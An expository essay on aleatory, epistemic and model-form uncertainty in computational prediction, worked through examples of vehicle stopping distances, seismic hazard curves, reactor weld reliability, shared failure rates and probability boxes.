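# Aleatory, epistemic and model-form uncertainty in computational prediction

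## Computer predictions and their sources of uncertainty

A computational prediction is a statement about the real world obtained by solving a mathematical model on a computer. Engineers use such predictions to judge designs that are too expensive to test, and weather services use them to forecast tomorrow's temperature. The predictions are almost never exactly right, and uncertainty quantification is the field that studies how wrong they may be. Practitioners distinguish several kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty comes from variation that the analyst treats as random and does not expect to reduce. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data or better theory could in principle reduce. *Model-form* uncertainty is uncertainty about what the model's equations leave out or misdescribe, and how much error this causes in the prediction.

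### From a model to a number

The distance a car needs to stop makes a convenient example. The car covers some ground at full speed while the driver notices a hazard and reaches for the brake, and more ground while it slows down. Write v for the speed, t for the reaction time and a for the deceleration, meaning the speed the car loses in each second of braking. The stopping distance is then

d = vt + v²/(2a)

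That line is a mathematical model, a simplified description of part of the world in equations. Its inputs are numbers that describe the system (the speed, the driver, the brakes) and its surroundings (the grip of the road, which enters here only through a). Its output is the quantity of interest, the number that somebody needs for a decision. The US National Academies, in a 2012 report on the reliability of complex models, insist that any statement about uncertainty refer to a specified quantity of interest, because one model can be good for one quantity and poor for another. For example, a braking model that predicts the stopping distance correctly may be useless for predicting the temperature of the brake discs.

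Road designers use this equation to decide how far ahead a driver must be able to see. In *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design*, Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow (2025) proposed new inputs for the US design guide, taken from recordings of crashes and near-crashes in ordinary traffic. They proposed a reaction time of 2.2 seconds and, for fast roads, a deceleration of 11.8 feet per second per second. About nine in ten drivers react faster than this, and about nine in ten brake harder. With these values, a car moving at 60 miles per hour (88 feet per second) travels 194 feet before braking starts and 328 feet while braking, a total of 522 feet (159 metres).

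Few models of practical interest have a solution that can be written as a short formula. Most are differential equations, which describe how quantities change from moment to moment, and a computer solves them approximately, in small steps. Suppose a program simulates braking by advancing the car one second at a time and treating its speed as constant within each second. It calculates a braking distance of 374 feet, which is about 45 feet too long. With steps of a tenth of a second the result is 333 feet, and with steps of a hundredth it is 328.6. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to the step, but smaller steps take more computing.

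Drivers differ, so a single stopping distance leaves out much of the variation. An analyst who wants the whole range can draw a reaction time and a deceleration at random from the recorded values, compute the distance, and repeat this thousands of times (the Monte Carlo method). Analysts usually present the result as a cumulative distribution, which gives, for each value x, the probability that the uncertain quantity is x or less. Plotted against x, this probability rises from 0 to 1 and never falls.

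For a car at 60 miles per hour, Savolainen and colleagues calculated stopping distances with a mean of 305 feet. The 85th percentile was 417 feet, the 90th was 458 feet and the 99th was 691 feet. The design figure of 522 feet is therefore well above the 90th percentile, although about one driver in ten reacts more slowly than it assumes and about one in ten brakes more gently. This is probably because drivers who do both are rarer than drivers who do one or the other.

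### Verification and validation

A program needs two checks before anyone should trust its predictions. *Verification* tests whether the program solves the model's equations correctly. *Validation* compares the model's predictions with measurements.

Verification includes shrinking the time step until the computed braking distance stops changing, and checking the program for mistakes. A program that treats 60 miles per hour as 60 feet per second will converge to a wrong answer, however small the time step. A hand calculation or a test problem with a known solution can reveal this error without a road test.

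Validating a braking model requires measurements from real cars in conditions like those where the model will be used. In a 1997 test-track study that Savolainen and colleagues cite, drivers decelerated at an average of 29.3 feet per second per second. In the recordings from ordinary traffic, the average was 22.0. At 60 miles per hour, the equation gives a braking distance of 132 feet with the track figure and 176 feet with the traffic figure, a third more. A model tuned and checked on the track would have passed its test and still misled a road designer. This is why the National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction*, a chapter of the 2012 report, rejects the unqualified phrase "validated model". A proper claim specifies the quantity, the accuracy and the conditions, such as that the model predicts stopping distance to within 20 feet for passenger cars on dry, level asphalt between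 30 and 60 miles per hour.

The order of the two checks matters as well. The engineers Christopher Roy and William Oberkampf explain why with a piece of bookkeeping. Roy and Oberkampf, in *Simulation Verification and Validation*, split the difference between a simulation and nature into four parts:

total error = numerical error + coding error + model error + measurement error

The list includes measurement error because an analyst can compare the model only with measurements, not with nature directly. The errors can have opposite signs and cancel. On a road that falls by 6 percent, the stopping distance from 60 miles per hour is 586 feet with a correction for the slope. The level-road equation gives 522 feet, and the crude program with the one-second step gives 568. Someone who tested that program on the hill without verifying it first would find rather good agreement, but improving the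 time step would make the agreement worse.

Analysts cannot calculate any of the four parts directly, because they have neither the true value nor a perfect computer. They can only estimate the size of each error, which makes each one an uncertainty.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, name three sources of uncertainty: the inputs, the numerical approximation and the form of the model. Cambridge University Press lists the same three in its description of the second edition of their textbook.

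Inputs get most of the attention as a source of uncertainty. In the example, the inputs are the speed, the reaction time and the deceleration, and an analyst can study their effect by rerunning the model with other values.

Numerical approximation covers errors from the time step and from rounding and, for bookkeeping purposes, programming mistakes. Some researchers treat these errors as random and add up their variances. Roy and Oberkampf reject that practice, and the braking program supports their view. With a one-second step, it gives 374 feet on every run, which is too long by the same amount each time, so the error is a bias. Roy and Oberkampf recommend removing such errors with more computing where the budget allows, and otherwise stating an interval for them.

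*Model form* means the assumptions, variables and equations that make up a model, as opposed to the numbers that go into it. The stopping equation has no term for slope. It also assumes that reaction time *t* and deceleration *a* are the same at every speed, which is doubtful. AASHTO (1994), the association of US state highway officials, wrote in its design manual that speed and surroundings probably influence reaction time. *Evaluating Relationships Between Perception-Reaction Times, Emergency Deceleration Rates*, a more recent research brief from UGPTI, a transport institute in North Dakota, found that both reaction time and deceleration change with speed.

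*Model-form error* is the part of a prediction's error that remains when the inputs, parameters and numerical solution are as good as they can be. *Model-form uncertainty* is what the analyst does not know about the size and direction of that error. Statisticians often represent the error with a discrepancy function, a term added to the model's output.

### Two natures of uncertainty

Uncertainties can be sorted by source or by nature. For the second, Roy and Oberkampf follow the custom among risk analysts of recognising two kinds, aleatory and epistemic.

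The uncertainty in the reaction time of the next driver to come round the bend is aleatory. In the traffic recordings, reaction times averaged about 1.3 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.9, and timing another thousand drivers would describe that spread more exactly without making it any narrower. The average is a single number for a given population of drivers, so uncertainty about it is epistemic, and better data can shrink it. People have used quite different values for this average. The British Highway Code, the official guide for road users, uses 0.67 seconds, while *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances*, by the road-safety charity Brake, reports that the Transport Research Laboratory reviewed the literature and arrived at 1.5. At 60 miles per hour, a driver would cover 59 feet before braking under the first value and 132 feet under the second. Very often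 one input carries both kinds of uncertainty. For example, an analyst who has timed three drivers faces real variation among drivers and has only a vague idea of how it is distributed.

The National Academies use an example from weapons manufacture to show why the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty matters. Suppose a production line turns out 10 percent duds, at random. Each weapon then has a 0.1 probability of failure. The probability is the same if the line is perfect but the design rests on speculative science that experts give a 10 percent chance of being wrong, in which case no weapon works. However, the probability that two given weapons both fail is 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. For a stockpile of a hundred, total failure is practically impossible in the first case but still has a probability of 0.1 in the second. A reader given a 10 percent probability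 of brake failure would likewise need to know whether it referred to scattered defects or to a suspected flaw in every car of the series.

The terminology is not fully settled. Aleatory uncertainty is also called "variability", "stochastic" or "irreducible" uncertainty, and epistemic uncertainty is also called "reducible" or "ignorance" uncertainty. The National Academies' *Glossary of Terms Related to Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification* lists "systematic error" as a synonym for aleatory uncertainty, while other writers use that term for epistemic uncertainty. Specialists also disagree about how to divide the two, and about whether the distinction is a feature of the world or depends on the analyst's purposes.

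### How the three terms fit together

Sources and natures cross each other, as the stopping distance shows:

| Source | Aleatory | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Reaction time differs from driver to driver | The average reaction time is uncertain: 0.67 or 1.5 seconds? |
| Numerical approximation | Normally nothing: the same program repeats the same error | The exact error due to the time step is unknown |
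| Model form | Normally nothing, though an omitted variable can look like random scatter | The equation has no slope term and holds reaction time constant at all speeds |

The familiar list "aleatory, epistemic, model-form" mixes two natures of uncertainty, aleatory and epistemic, with one source of it, model form. Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, class the uncertainty that model form causes as epistemic because further experiments or a better model can reduce it.

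The scatter mentioned in the bottom row can come from a variable that the model leaves out. The same car, braking from the same speed, will stop in different distances on different roads. If the record omits slope, that variation looks like chance. The National Academies trace variability in a measured quantity either to random processes or to "hidden" variables missing from the model.

Even if model-form uncertainty is epistemic, a separate name is useful in practice because varying a model's inputs does not reveal it. An analyst can run the model with reaction times of 0.67 seconds, 1.5 seconds and ten thousand values in between to see how the distance changes, but every run uses the same equation. That equation has no term for hills, so the spread of answers, however wide, contains no information about their effect.

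Tuning the deceleration does not help much either. Lowering it from 11.8 to 9.87 feet per second squared makes the level-road equation give the correct stopping distance of 586 feet on the 6 percent downgrade, but the equation then also gives 586 feet on level ground, which is 64 feet too long.

An analyst who suspects that slope matters can add a slope term and vary it. The National Research Council's *Sources of Uncertainty and Error* (2012), another chapter of the Academies' report, describes the general method, which is to give the doubtful part of the model's form a parameter so that uncertainty about form becomes uncertainty about an input. This works only for omissions that somebody has thought of. For the rest, the Council judged in 2012 that methods for expressing model-form error were "in their infancy" compared with those for parameters. It also found that common practice concentrated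 on inputs and gave other sources much less attention.

This imbalance can make a careful analysis misleading. The National Academies call model inadequacy the most difficult part of the analysis and arguably the most important, since a full account of every other uncertainty may mean nothing if the model is grossly wrong. Some modeling assumptions are hard even to notice, such as those Roy and Oberkampf mention about whether a system's environment will be normal, abnormal or hostile, and about damage and misuse.

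### What a safety proof establishes

Assumptions about the environment matter most where someone claims certainty. A safety proof is a mathematical demonstration that a system meets a specification, given a stated model of its environment. For a car, the specification might be that it stops short of any obstacle. The environment model might have a level road, a speed of at most 60 miles per hour, a reaction time of at most 2.2 seconds, a deceleration of at least 11.8 feet per second per second, and stationary obstacles that come into view at least 525 feet ahead. Stopping distance rises with speed and reaction time and falls with deceleration, so no permitted combination exceeds 522 feet, which proves that the car meets the specification. On a 6 percent downgrade, however, the car may need 586 feet. It can then hit an obstacle even though the theorem is true, because the slope violates one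 of the theorem's premises. A proof, like verification, can establish what follows from the equations, but people have to measure whether the road is level. A proof about an AI system depends on its environment model in the same way.

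## Variability versus lack of knowledge

"Probability" can mean how often something happens (its aleatory sense) or how strongly somebody expects it to happen (its epistemic sense). *Aleatory* comes from *alea*, Latin for a dice game, and *epistemic* from *episteme*, Greek for knowledge. The two senses have had so many other names that the risk analyst Kaplan headed a table of them "Linguistic Chaos".

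### From reactors to earthquakes

Nuclear engineers put the distinction to practical use in probabilistic risk assessments, which calculate how often combinations of failures would damage a reactor core. The inputs include numbers such as the probability that a pump fails when an operator switches it on. Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012), in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, interpret such a probability as the fraction of a very large population of equivalent components that would fail under equivalent demands. This fraction describes aleatory variation among components. Because operating data are sparse, analysts don't know this fraction exactly, so they put an epistemic probability distribution over its possible values. The calculated frequency of core damage is likewise aleatory, with an epistemic distribution over its possible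 values. NUREG-1150, a 1990 study of five US nuclear plants, applied this scheme extensively.

*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) turned the practice into a rule for earthquake specialists. It recommended that analysts keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart throughout and show users the epistemic part in full. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), a group of seven experts, prepared this guidance for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy. A seismic hazard analysis produces a curve that gives, for each strength of ground shaking, the probability per year that a site will experience something stronger. Aleatory uncertainty about when and where the next earthquake strikes and how the ground responds goes into each curve. Epistemic uncertainty about which description of the faults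 is right produces a family of curves, from which the analyst calculates a mean curve and fractile curves, such as the median.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that many hazard studies had used the guidance in the fifteen years after its publication, and Ake, Munson and colleagues (2018) updated it in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*. It also drew early criticism from the National Research Council panel that reviewed the 1997 report. In the chapter *Treatment of Uncertainty*, the panel found no clear rationale in the report for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, which requires far more effort and expertise than most hazard studies can provide. The panel also pointed out that SSHAC itself had called the division "somewhat arbitrary" and had denied that the two kinds differ fundamentally in nature. SSHAC's own doubts make it reasonable to ask what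 the distinction represents.

### Three cases

Roy and Oberkampf use a manufactured part as an example. Suppose a factory cuts rods to a nominal 100 millimetres, and their lengths vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 millimetres. "This part", the rod on the bench, has a single length that is unknown until somebody measures it, so the uncertainty is epistemic. "Any part" from the line has a distribution of lengths, and measuring one rod does not narrow it, so the uncertainty is aleatory. The type of uncertainty therefore depends on the question being asked. A fitter who needs this rod to go into a particular slot has an epistemic problem, while a designer choosing the clearance for the whole series has an aleatory one. For the designer's problem, *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* describes reliability as the long-run proportion of systems that meet a requirement, and suggests that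 the input distributions for such a calculation may need to contain only aleatory uncertainty.

The Council's panel uses a coin toss as an example. Before the toss, all the uncertainty about the result is aleatory. Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the same amount of uncertainty is epistemic. A rational person should bet at the same odds in both cases, but there is a result to find out only after the toss. Someone who may choose a side in an even-money bet of 10 pounds could then sensibly pay almost 10 pounds to look under the hand, because looking turns an average gain of zero into a certain gain of 10 pounds.

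An analyst can treat earthquakes in the eastern United States as striking at random across a region at a constant average rate, which makes most of the uncertainty aleatory. A more detailed model would include individual faults, whose number, positions, orientations and states of stress are uncertain. Because little is known about these faults, the panel expects the total uncertainty and the mean hazard curve to stay about the same, but much more of the uncertainty would be epistemic. *Transfer of aleatory to epistemic uncertainty within earthquake ground motion prediction* (Douglas, 2017) illustrates the same shift for the shaking that an earthquake causes. Part of the scatter in recorded shaking comes from differences in how hard the ground is, just as the missing slope adds scatter to the braking records. Once a model includes ground hardness, the hardness at a given site is a fact that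 the analyst may not yet know.

### The case for real chance

The most natural reading is that the line marks real chance. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) defines aleatory uncertainty in this way, as what would remain even under perfect knowledge. Physics supplies the best argument for it. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, concede that a die is random only for a model that does not track its motion in detail, since enough microscopic information would determine the roll. Radioactive decay is different. Under standard quantum mechanics no richer model would predict the moment at which an atom decays, so the randomness is a matter of physical law. (Some physicists favour interpretations in which even decay is determined, but this is a minority concern in engineering.)

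This argument defends the distinction between variability and lack of knowledge in the quantum domain, where few engineers work. Rod lengths, reaction times and floods are much more like the die than the atom, and Unwin and colleagues accept that outside that domain "irreducible" is more a matter of practicality than of principle.

A more modest and more defensible view treats variability as a property of a population. Whatever makes one driver slower than another, a certain fraction of drivers need more than two seconds to react, and analysts who begin with different opinions will converge on that fraction as recordings accumulate. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) makes a similar distinction for a levee. The highest future water level is aleatory and follows a distribution, whereas the levee's capacity to withstand a given level is epistemic,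 because the levee already exists and has a definite strength. However, a frequency depends on a population, and someone has to choose which one to use. The next driver round the bend belongs to the populations of all drivers, drivers over seventy and drivers at night, and the frequency of slow reactions may differ in each.

### What the modeller expects to reduce

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, the structural engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen (2009) proposed a test that avoids metaphysical questions. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees no such possibility. A project can then use the labels to identify where spending more money could improve knowledge.

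The test works in all three cases. Measuring this rod with a caliper will settle its length but will not narrow the spread of the series. Lifting a hand shows how the coin landed, but no observation can show the result of a toss that has yet to happen. An analyst may treat earthquakes as random if there is no prospect of mapping the faults, but not if there is a budget for a survey. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025), which applies the idea to language models, concludes that in general the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model.

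The drawback is that two competent people can classify the same quantity differently and both be right, because they have different budgets or deadlines. This is harmless while the labels only guide research. The Council's panel objects when the labels influence a decision, because the choice among equally legitimate models would then influence the decision too, and somebody would have to justify that choice.

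If the line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty exists only inside a model, it is not obvious which side doubt about the model itself belongs on. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the line a decision about where to stop refining and keeps "epistemic" for unknown quantities inside the model. It puts doubt about whether the variables and the class of model are adequate in a third category, "ontological" uncertainty, and lists "model-form uncertainty" among the other names for it. Roy and Oberkampf class the same doubt as epistemic. The disagreement is mainly about words, since both schemes separate this doubt from aleatory uncertainty.

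### Probability as degree of belief

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti wrote that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". He meant that a probability expresses what a person believes, given what that person knows, and is not a property of the world. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, defends this view with the example of a computer program that prints either 1 or 0. The program may be calculating the 10,000th binary digit of pi, or it may be drawing on a source of physical randomness. A person who cannot see inside the program is uncertain in either case, and has to express that uncertainty with the same kind of number.

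Frequencies still matter on this view. If the program prints 1 in a known fraction f of its runs, and a person knows nothing else that distinguishes one run from another, that person's degree of belief that the next run will print 1 must equal f. On this view, the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is only a way of classifying a person's beliefs.

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), which issues a model code for calculating the failure probabilities of structures, interprets those probabilities as degrees of belief. It gives its reasons in *Bayesian Interpretation of Probabilities*. If the probabilities were frequencies, N similar structures that each fail at a rate p per year would suffer about pTN failures in T years. For a thousand bridges, fifty years and a rate of one in a million, that is 0.05 failures, which no record of real bridges could confirm.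 The committee adds that a frequency interpretation requires a stationary world and ample data, and that structural design has neither. The calculated probabilities also leave out gross errors, such as blunders in design or construction, which the committee names as a main reason they differ from observed failure rates. In *The meaning of probability in probabilistic safety analysis*, Watson argues that treating the probabilities in a safety analysis as measured physical properties of the plant contradicts all the standard philosophical theories of probability.

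Calling everything belief does not abolish the two layers, though. De Finetti's own representation theorem brings them back. Suppose that a person regards a long series of trials as exchangeable, which means that only the number of failures matters to that person and not their order. The theorem shows that the person's probability of k failures in n trials must then have the form

P(k failures in n trials) = ∫ C(n,k) fᵏ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ π(f) df

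Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. The part with the powers of f describes chance variation at a fixed failure rate f, and the distribution π(f) represents uncertainty about that rate. SSHAC cited this theorem as a basis for its rule. The Council's panel replied, with some justification, that the theorem shows how to combine the two uncertainties but not how to separate them in practice or what to decide afterwards.

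### The debate today

The debate continues in *Structural Safety*, the journal that published Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen. Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, report that the meaning of a failure probability is still under discussion after more than fifty years of use. They compare the frequency and belief interpretations with a "nominal" one, in which the probability is conditional on a model and the available observations, and probabilistic methods mainly serve to keep decisions consistent with the model and the observations. Their recommendations follow those of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS).

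Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, use more realist language. They describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer, so that engineers look "with imperfect glasses at a random reality". They focus more on changing practice than on defending this view, because they find that many authors still mix the two types of uncertainty in their calculations.

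An example from their paper shows how mixing the two kinds of uncertainty can hide information. A structure has a strength with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and carries a load with mean 20 and standard deviation 4. If both follow normal distributions, the load exceeds the strength with probability 0.0027. Li and colleagues point out that nobody knows these means and deviations exactly. If the mean strength were 45, the failure probability would be 0.0101, and if it were 55, 0.0006. If these two values are equally likely, the average failure probability is 0.0054, twice the original figure, even though the expected mean strength is still 50. A single number also hides that a few more strength tests might change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Li and colleagues recommend keeping the two kinds of uncertainty separate and representing the epistemic kind with intervals, fuzzy sets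 or a second layer of probability.

Both papers can be right about their main point. Someone who believes that every probability is a degree of belief can still have non-philosophical reasons to keep the two layers separate.

### Shared ignorance

The most important of these reasons, already visible in the weapons stockpile, is that ignorance can link events that would otherwise be independent. Take two components, each with an average failure probability of 0.1. If the failures are independent, both components fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Now suppose that the components come from the same supplier and share one unknown failure rate, equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19. The average is still 0.1. But the probability that both fail is

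½ × 0.01² + ½ × 0.19² = 0.0181

which is almost twice as high. The reason is that the failure of one component is evidence about the other. After one failure, the probability that the rate is 0.19 rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and the probability that the other component fails rises from 0.1 to 0.181.

In general, the probability that both components fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of that rate, here 0.01 + 0.0081. The error from assuming independence grows as more redundant components are added. For three components, the shared rate gives 0.0034 instead of 0.001, and for ten it gives about 300 times the result of the independent calculation. The weapons of doubtful design are the extreme case, where the only possible rates are 0 and 1.

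The increase arises because the two components share the same unknown rate. If each had its own unknown rate, unrelated to the other's, the probability that both fail would return to 0.01. For a system that stops when either component fails, sharing the rate lowers the probability of a stoppage from 0.19 with independent failures to 0.1819, because more of the failures coincide.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen stress this dependence and warn that analysts may overlook it if they model the character of an uncertainty wrongly. They demonstrate it for systems of components and for reliability over time, where a structure has the same unknown strength from year to year. The numbers above also illustrate the second case. If a structure fails with probability 0.1 each year, independently, it survives ten years with probability 0.35. If its yearly rate is fixed but unknown, either 0.01 or 0.19, the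 survival probability is 0.51. Ten years without failure would then be good evidence for the lower rate and would reduce the estimated probability of failure in the eleventh year to about 0.03, whereas in the independent model it would remain 0.1.

### Reclassifying a reactor weld

Some analysts think ambiguity about the labels "aleatory" and "epistemic" is unimportant as long as it doesn't change a study's conclusions. Unwin and colleagues tested this with a model of a weld in the pipework of a pressurized-water reactor. The model calculates when a crack starts, how fast it grows, and what pressure would burst the pipe after 60 years.

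The analysis used two nested loops of random draws. The outer loop draws a value for each epistemic input and holds it fixed while the inner loop makes 3,000 draws of the aleatory inputs. With 3,000 outer draws, this gives nine million burst pressures for each case. Seven cases used identical probability distributions for the main inputs and differed only in which inputs were labeled aleatory and which epistemic. An eighth case placed the uncertainty in the parameters of two of the distributions.

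When the researchers pooled all nine million results, the labels made practically no difference, as expected, since pooling ignores them. In the seven cases with identical distributions, a crack started within 60 years in 96.17 to 96.26 percent of the draws.

Other summaries did change with the labels. One candidate for a cautious decision is the value that the inner-loop average of burst pressure exceeds with 95 percent probability. It varied by more than 30 megapascals between cases, about twice the pipe's operating pressure of 15.5 megapascals. The results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the residual stress, which welding leaves in the metal, was labelled aleatory or epistemic. With an aleatory label, every inner loop averages over the whole range of stresses, so the averages are close together, whereas an epistemic label gives each inner loop a single stress and the averages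 spread out. Low percentiles of the burst pressure were also sensitive to the labels. Unwin and colleagues concluded that insights from such studies are unlikely to be robust in general, and that analysts who want to keep the distinction need better grounds for classifying inputs.

That report was a draft about a demonstration model, and several inputs were given a range of 10 percent either side of a published value, so the figure of 30 megapascals should not be applied to real plants. The mechanism is general, however. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* reproduces it with a model of a pipe, in which the time to a leak is the time a crack takes to start plus the time it takes to grow through the wall. Swapping which of the two times goes into the outer loop leaves the mean probability of a leak unchanged but moves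 its upper and lower bounds. These bounds measure how sensitive the result is to the variable in the outer loop, and are not confidence limits on the probability of a leak. According to the Waterloo page, the nested method is most suitable when the outer loop contains uncertainty about the parameters of a distribution, such as its mean, and the inner loop contains the variation that the distribution describes.

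### Decisions that depend on the label

Users of seismic hazard curves sometimes prefer the median to the mean because it is more stable, but the median can change when variability is reclassified as lack of knowledge. Suppose that damaging shaking has a probability of 0.001 per year in a model that treats all earthquakes as random. This model gives a single curve, so the mean and the median are both 0.001. A finer model says that an active fault lies under the site with probability 0.1, in which case the yearly probability is 0.0091, and that otherwise it is 0.0001. The mean is still 0.001, but the median falls to 0.0001, so a builder who designs for the median could reduce the apparent hazard tenfold without learning anything new about the site.

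The Council's panel therefore favours the mean, with one exception, taken from a 1995 study by Veneziano. If little new information is likely during the life of a project, the decision should rest on the present mean alone. If the mean may change, the decision should also take the possible changes into account. In the example, a survey that found the fault would raise the yearly probability to 0.0091, perhaps above a legal limit, and force the owner into expensive strengthening, whereas a survey that ruled the fault out would bring only a modest gain. An owner who expects a survey may therefore be better off building more strongly now.

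The panel notes that calculating a mean hazard does not require labeling each uncertainty correctly, as long as the total is right. This works for a single site on its own. A regulator who licenses twenty reactors with the same type of weld also needs to know which uncertainties the reactors share, and twenty separate means do not provide that information.

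## Describing ignorance with probabilities or with bounds

An analyst who separates variability from ignorance still has to express the ignorance in a form that a computer can use. Almost everyone describes variability with a probability distribution, but there are two main approaches to ignorance. Bayesians use a probability distribution for ignorance too, and interpret it as a degree of belief. The risk analyst Scott Ferson, William Oberkampf and others prefer an interval, which gives the lowest and highest values a quantity could have, with no claim about which values in between are more likely. *Experimental Uncertainty Estimation and Statistics for Data Having Interval Uncertainty* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2007) describes how to calculate means, medians and variances from data sets that contain such intervals.

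The emails in Kaizer's *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2020) include short statements of both positions. Ullrika Sahlin, a risk researcher, wrote that epistemic uncertainty calls for a subjective probability, which the analyst should make imprecise if there are caveats about the assessment. Ferson wrote that people who speak of epistemic uncertainty without qualification generally mean an interval. He added that even committed Bayesians, such as Tony O'Hagan, accept the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty but want to model both with probability distributions.

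### Adding ten unknown numbers

Suppose an engineer adds ten quantities and knows only that each lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic adds the lower limits and the upper limits separately, so the sum lies between 0 and 10.

The usual probabilistic treatment follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason and takes all possible values as equally probable if there is no reason to favour any of them. Each quantity then has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, with mean 0.5 and variance 1/12, and the sum of the ten quantities has a mean of 5. If the engineer also assumes that the quantities are independent, their variances add up to 10/12, so the sum has a standard deviation of 0.91. About 95 percent of the probability then lies between 3.2 and 6.8, and the probability of a sum above 9 is 1 in 3.6 million.

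This precision comes from assumptions rather than evidence, mostly from the assumption that the quantities are independent, which means that high values of some tend to offset low values of others. If the quantities were ten prices that all follow the price of copper, they might all be equal. Each could still have a uniform distribution, but their sum would then be uniform between 0 and 10 and would exceed 9 with probability 0.1.

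In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) reports asking a mailing list of risk analysts a smaller question of this type. If A lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and B between 0.3 and 0.5, what is the product of A and B? Of the 55 people who answered, about two thirds gave the interval from 0.06 to 0.2, and almost a third proposed a probabilistic calculation, usually with uniform distributions. That calculation gives the same range but makes products near the middle much more probable than those near the ends, and Ferson found nothing in the problem to justify this.

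He allowed that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for a single fixed number. He objected to using one in risk analysis, where extreme values may occur far more often than calculated. In another of his problems, two factors are multiplied. One is known only to lie within an interval, and the other has a known distribution. If a uniform distribution replaces the interval, the product falls below 1 about 15 percent of the time, but the true frequency could be as high as 50 percent.

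### Nested sampling and the p-box

Many calculations involve both variability and ignorance. Roy and Balch (2012), in *A Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Supersonic Nozzle Thrust*, use the example of a nozzle that must produce at least 2,600 newtons of thrust. The supply pressure varies from run to run, and hypothetical measurements give it a normal distribution with a mean of 6 megapascals and a standard deviation of 0.075. The effective radius of the exit depends on whether the thin layer of gas along the wall flows smoothly or becomes turbulent. Nobody knows which, so the radius could be anything from 0.016 to 0.020 metres. Roy and Balch proceed as follows:

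1. In the outer loop, pick a value of the radius from the interval and hold it fixed.
2. In the inner loop, draw 100 pressures at random from their distribution and calculate the thrust for each.
3. Plot the 100 thrusts as a cumulative distribution, which shows how thrust varies if the radius has the chosen value.
4. Repeat with other radii, including both ends of the interval, until there are 20 curves.
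5. At each value of thrust, mark the highest and the lowest of the 20 curves. These two edges form a *probability box*, or p-box.

The reactor-weld study also used nested loops, but its outer loop drew values from a probability distribution, so its results depended on how often each value came up. Here the radii have no probabilities, and only the extreme curves matter. The edges of the box slant because the pressure varies, and the box has width because the radius is unknown. If somebody measured the radius, the two edges would merge into a single curve, and if the pressure were constant, the box would become a rectangle.

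A horizontal line across the box gives the range of values for a chosen probability. The thrust that the nozzle exceeds in 95 percent of runs, for example, lies between 2,647.6 and 2,714.4 newtons. When Roy and Balch gave the radius a uniform distribution instead, they got a single value of 2,688.8 newtons, about 40 newtons above the lower limit. Either way, the nozzle meets its requirement of 2,600 newtons when only uncertainty in the inputs is counted. If the requirement had been 2,670 newtons, the uniform distribution would have hidden the possibility that the nozzle falls short of it.

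A vertical line gives an interval-valued probability. Crespo, Giesy and Kenny (2012), in *A Unifying Framework to Uncertainty Quantification of Polynomial Systems*, give an example that can be worked by hand. Let a be a random quantity distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, let e be an unknown constant between 0 and 1, and let g = a + e. If e is 0, g never exceeds 1.5, and if e is 1, it does so in half of all trials, so the probability that g exceeds 1.5 is between 0 and 0.5. An analyst who gave e a uniform distribution would report 1/8 (the article prints 1/16 by mistake).

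Twenty outer values may be too few. If the worst radius lies between two sampled ones, the box will be too narrow and its edges won't be bounds. Crespo and colleagues warn about this, and add that replacing the outer loop with a search for the worst case doesn't always help, since the search can stop at a value that is only the worst in its neighbourhood. Their method gives guaranteed bounds, but only for polynomial models with a moderate number of uncertain inputs.

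Analysts can also build a p-box directly from partial knowledge, as Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya explain in *Whereof one cannot speak*. If they know only the minimum and maximum of a varying quantity, the box is a rectangle. A known mean cuts off two of its corners, and a known median narrows the box to a single point at a probability of 0.5. Roughly speaking, each new piece of evidence rules out some of the distributions that were possible before.

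### Fixed unknowns in a p-box

Crespo and colleagues object that a p-box treats an unknown constant as if it were random. In their example, the left edge of the box for g rises steadily as g goes from 0 to 1, and the right edge as g goes from 1 to 2. For any constant e, the probability that g lies between 0.8 and 1.2 is between 0.2 and 0.4. But a p-box admits every distribution that fits between its edges. In one of these, g is always exactly 1, which could happen only if e changed from trial to trial to cancel the variation in a. In another, g never falls between 0.5 and 1.5. Someone who had just the box could conclude only that the probability is between 0 and 1, which is uninformative.

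I think the objection is correct about the edges, but it does not count against nested sampling, which produces the separate curves first.

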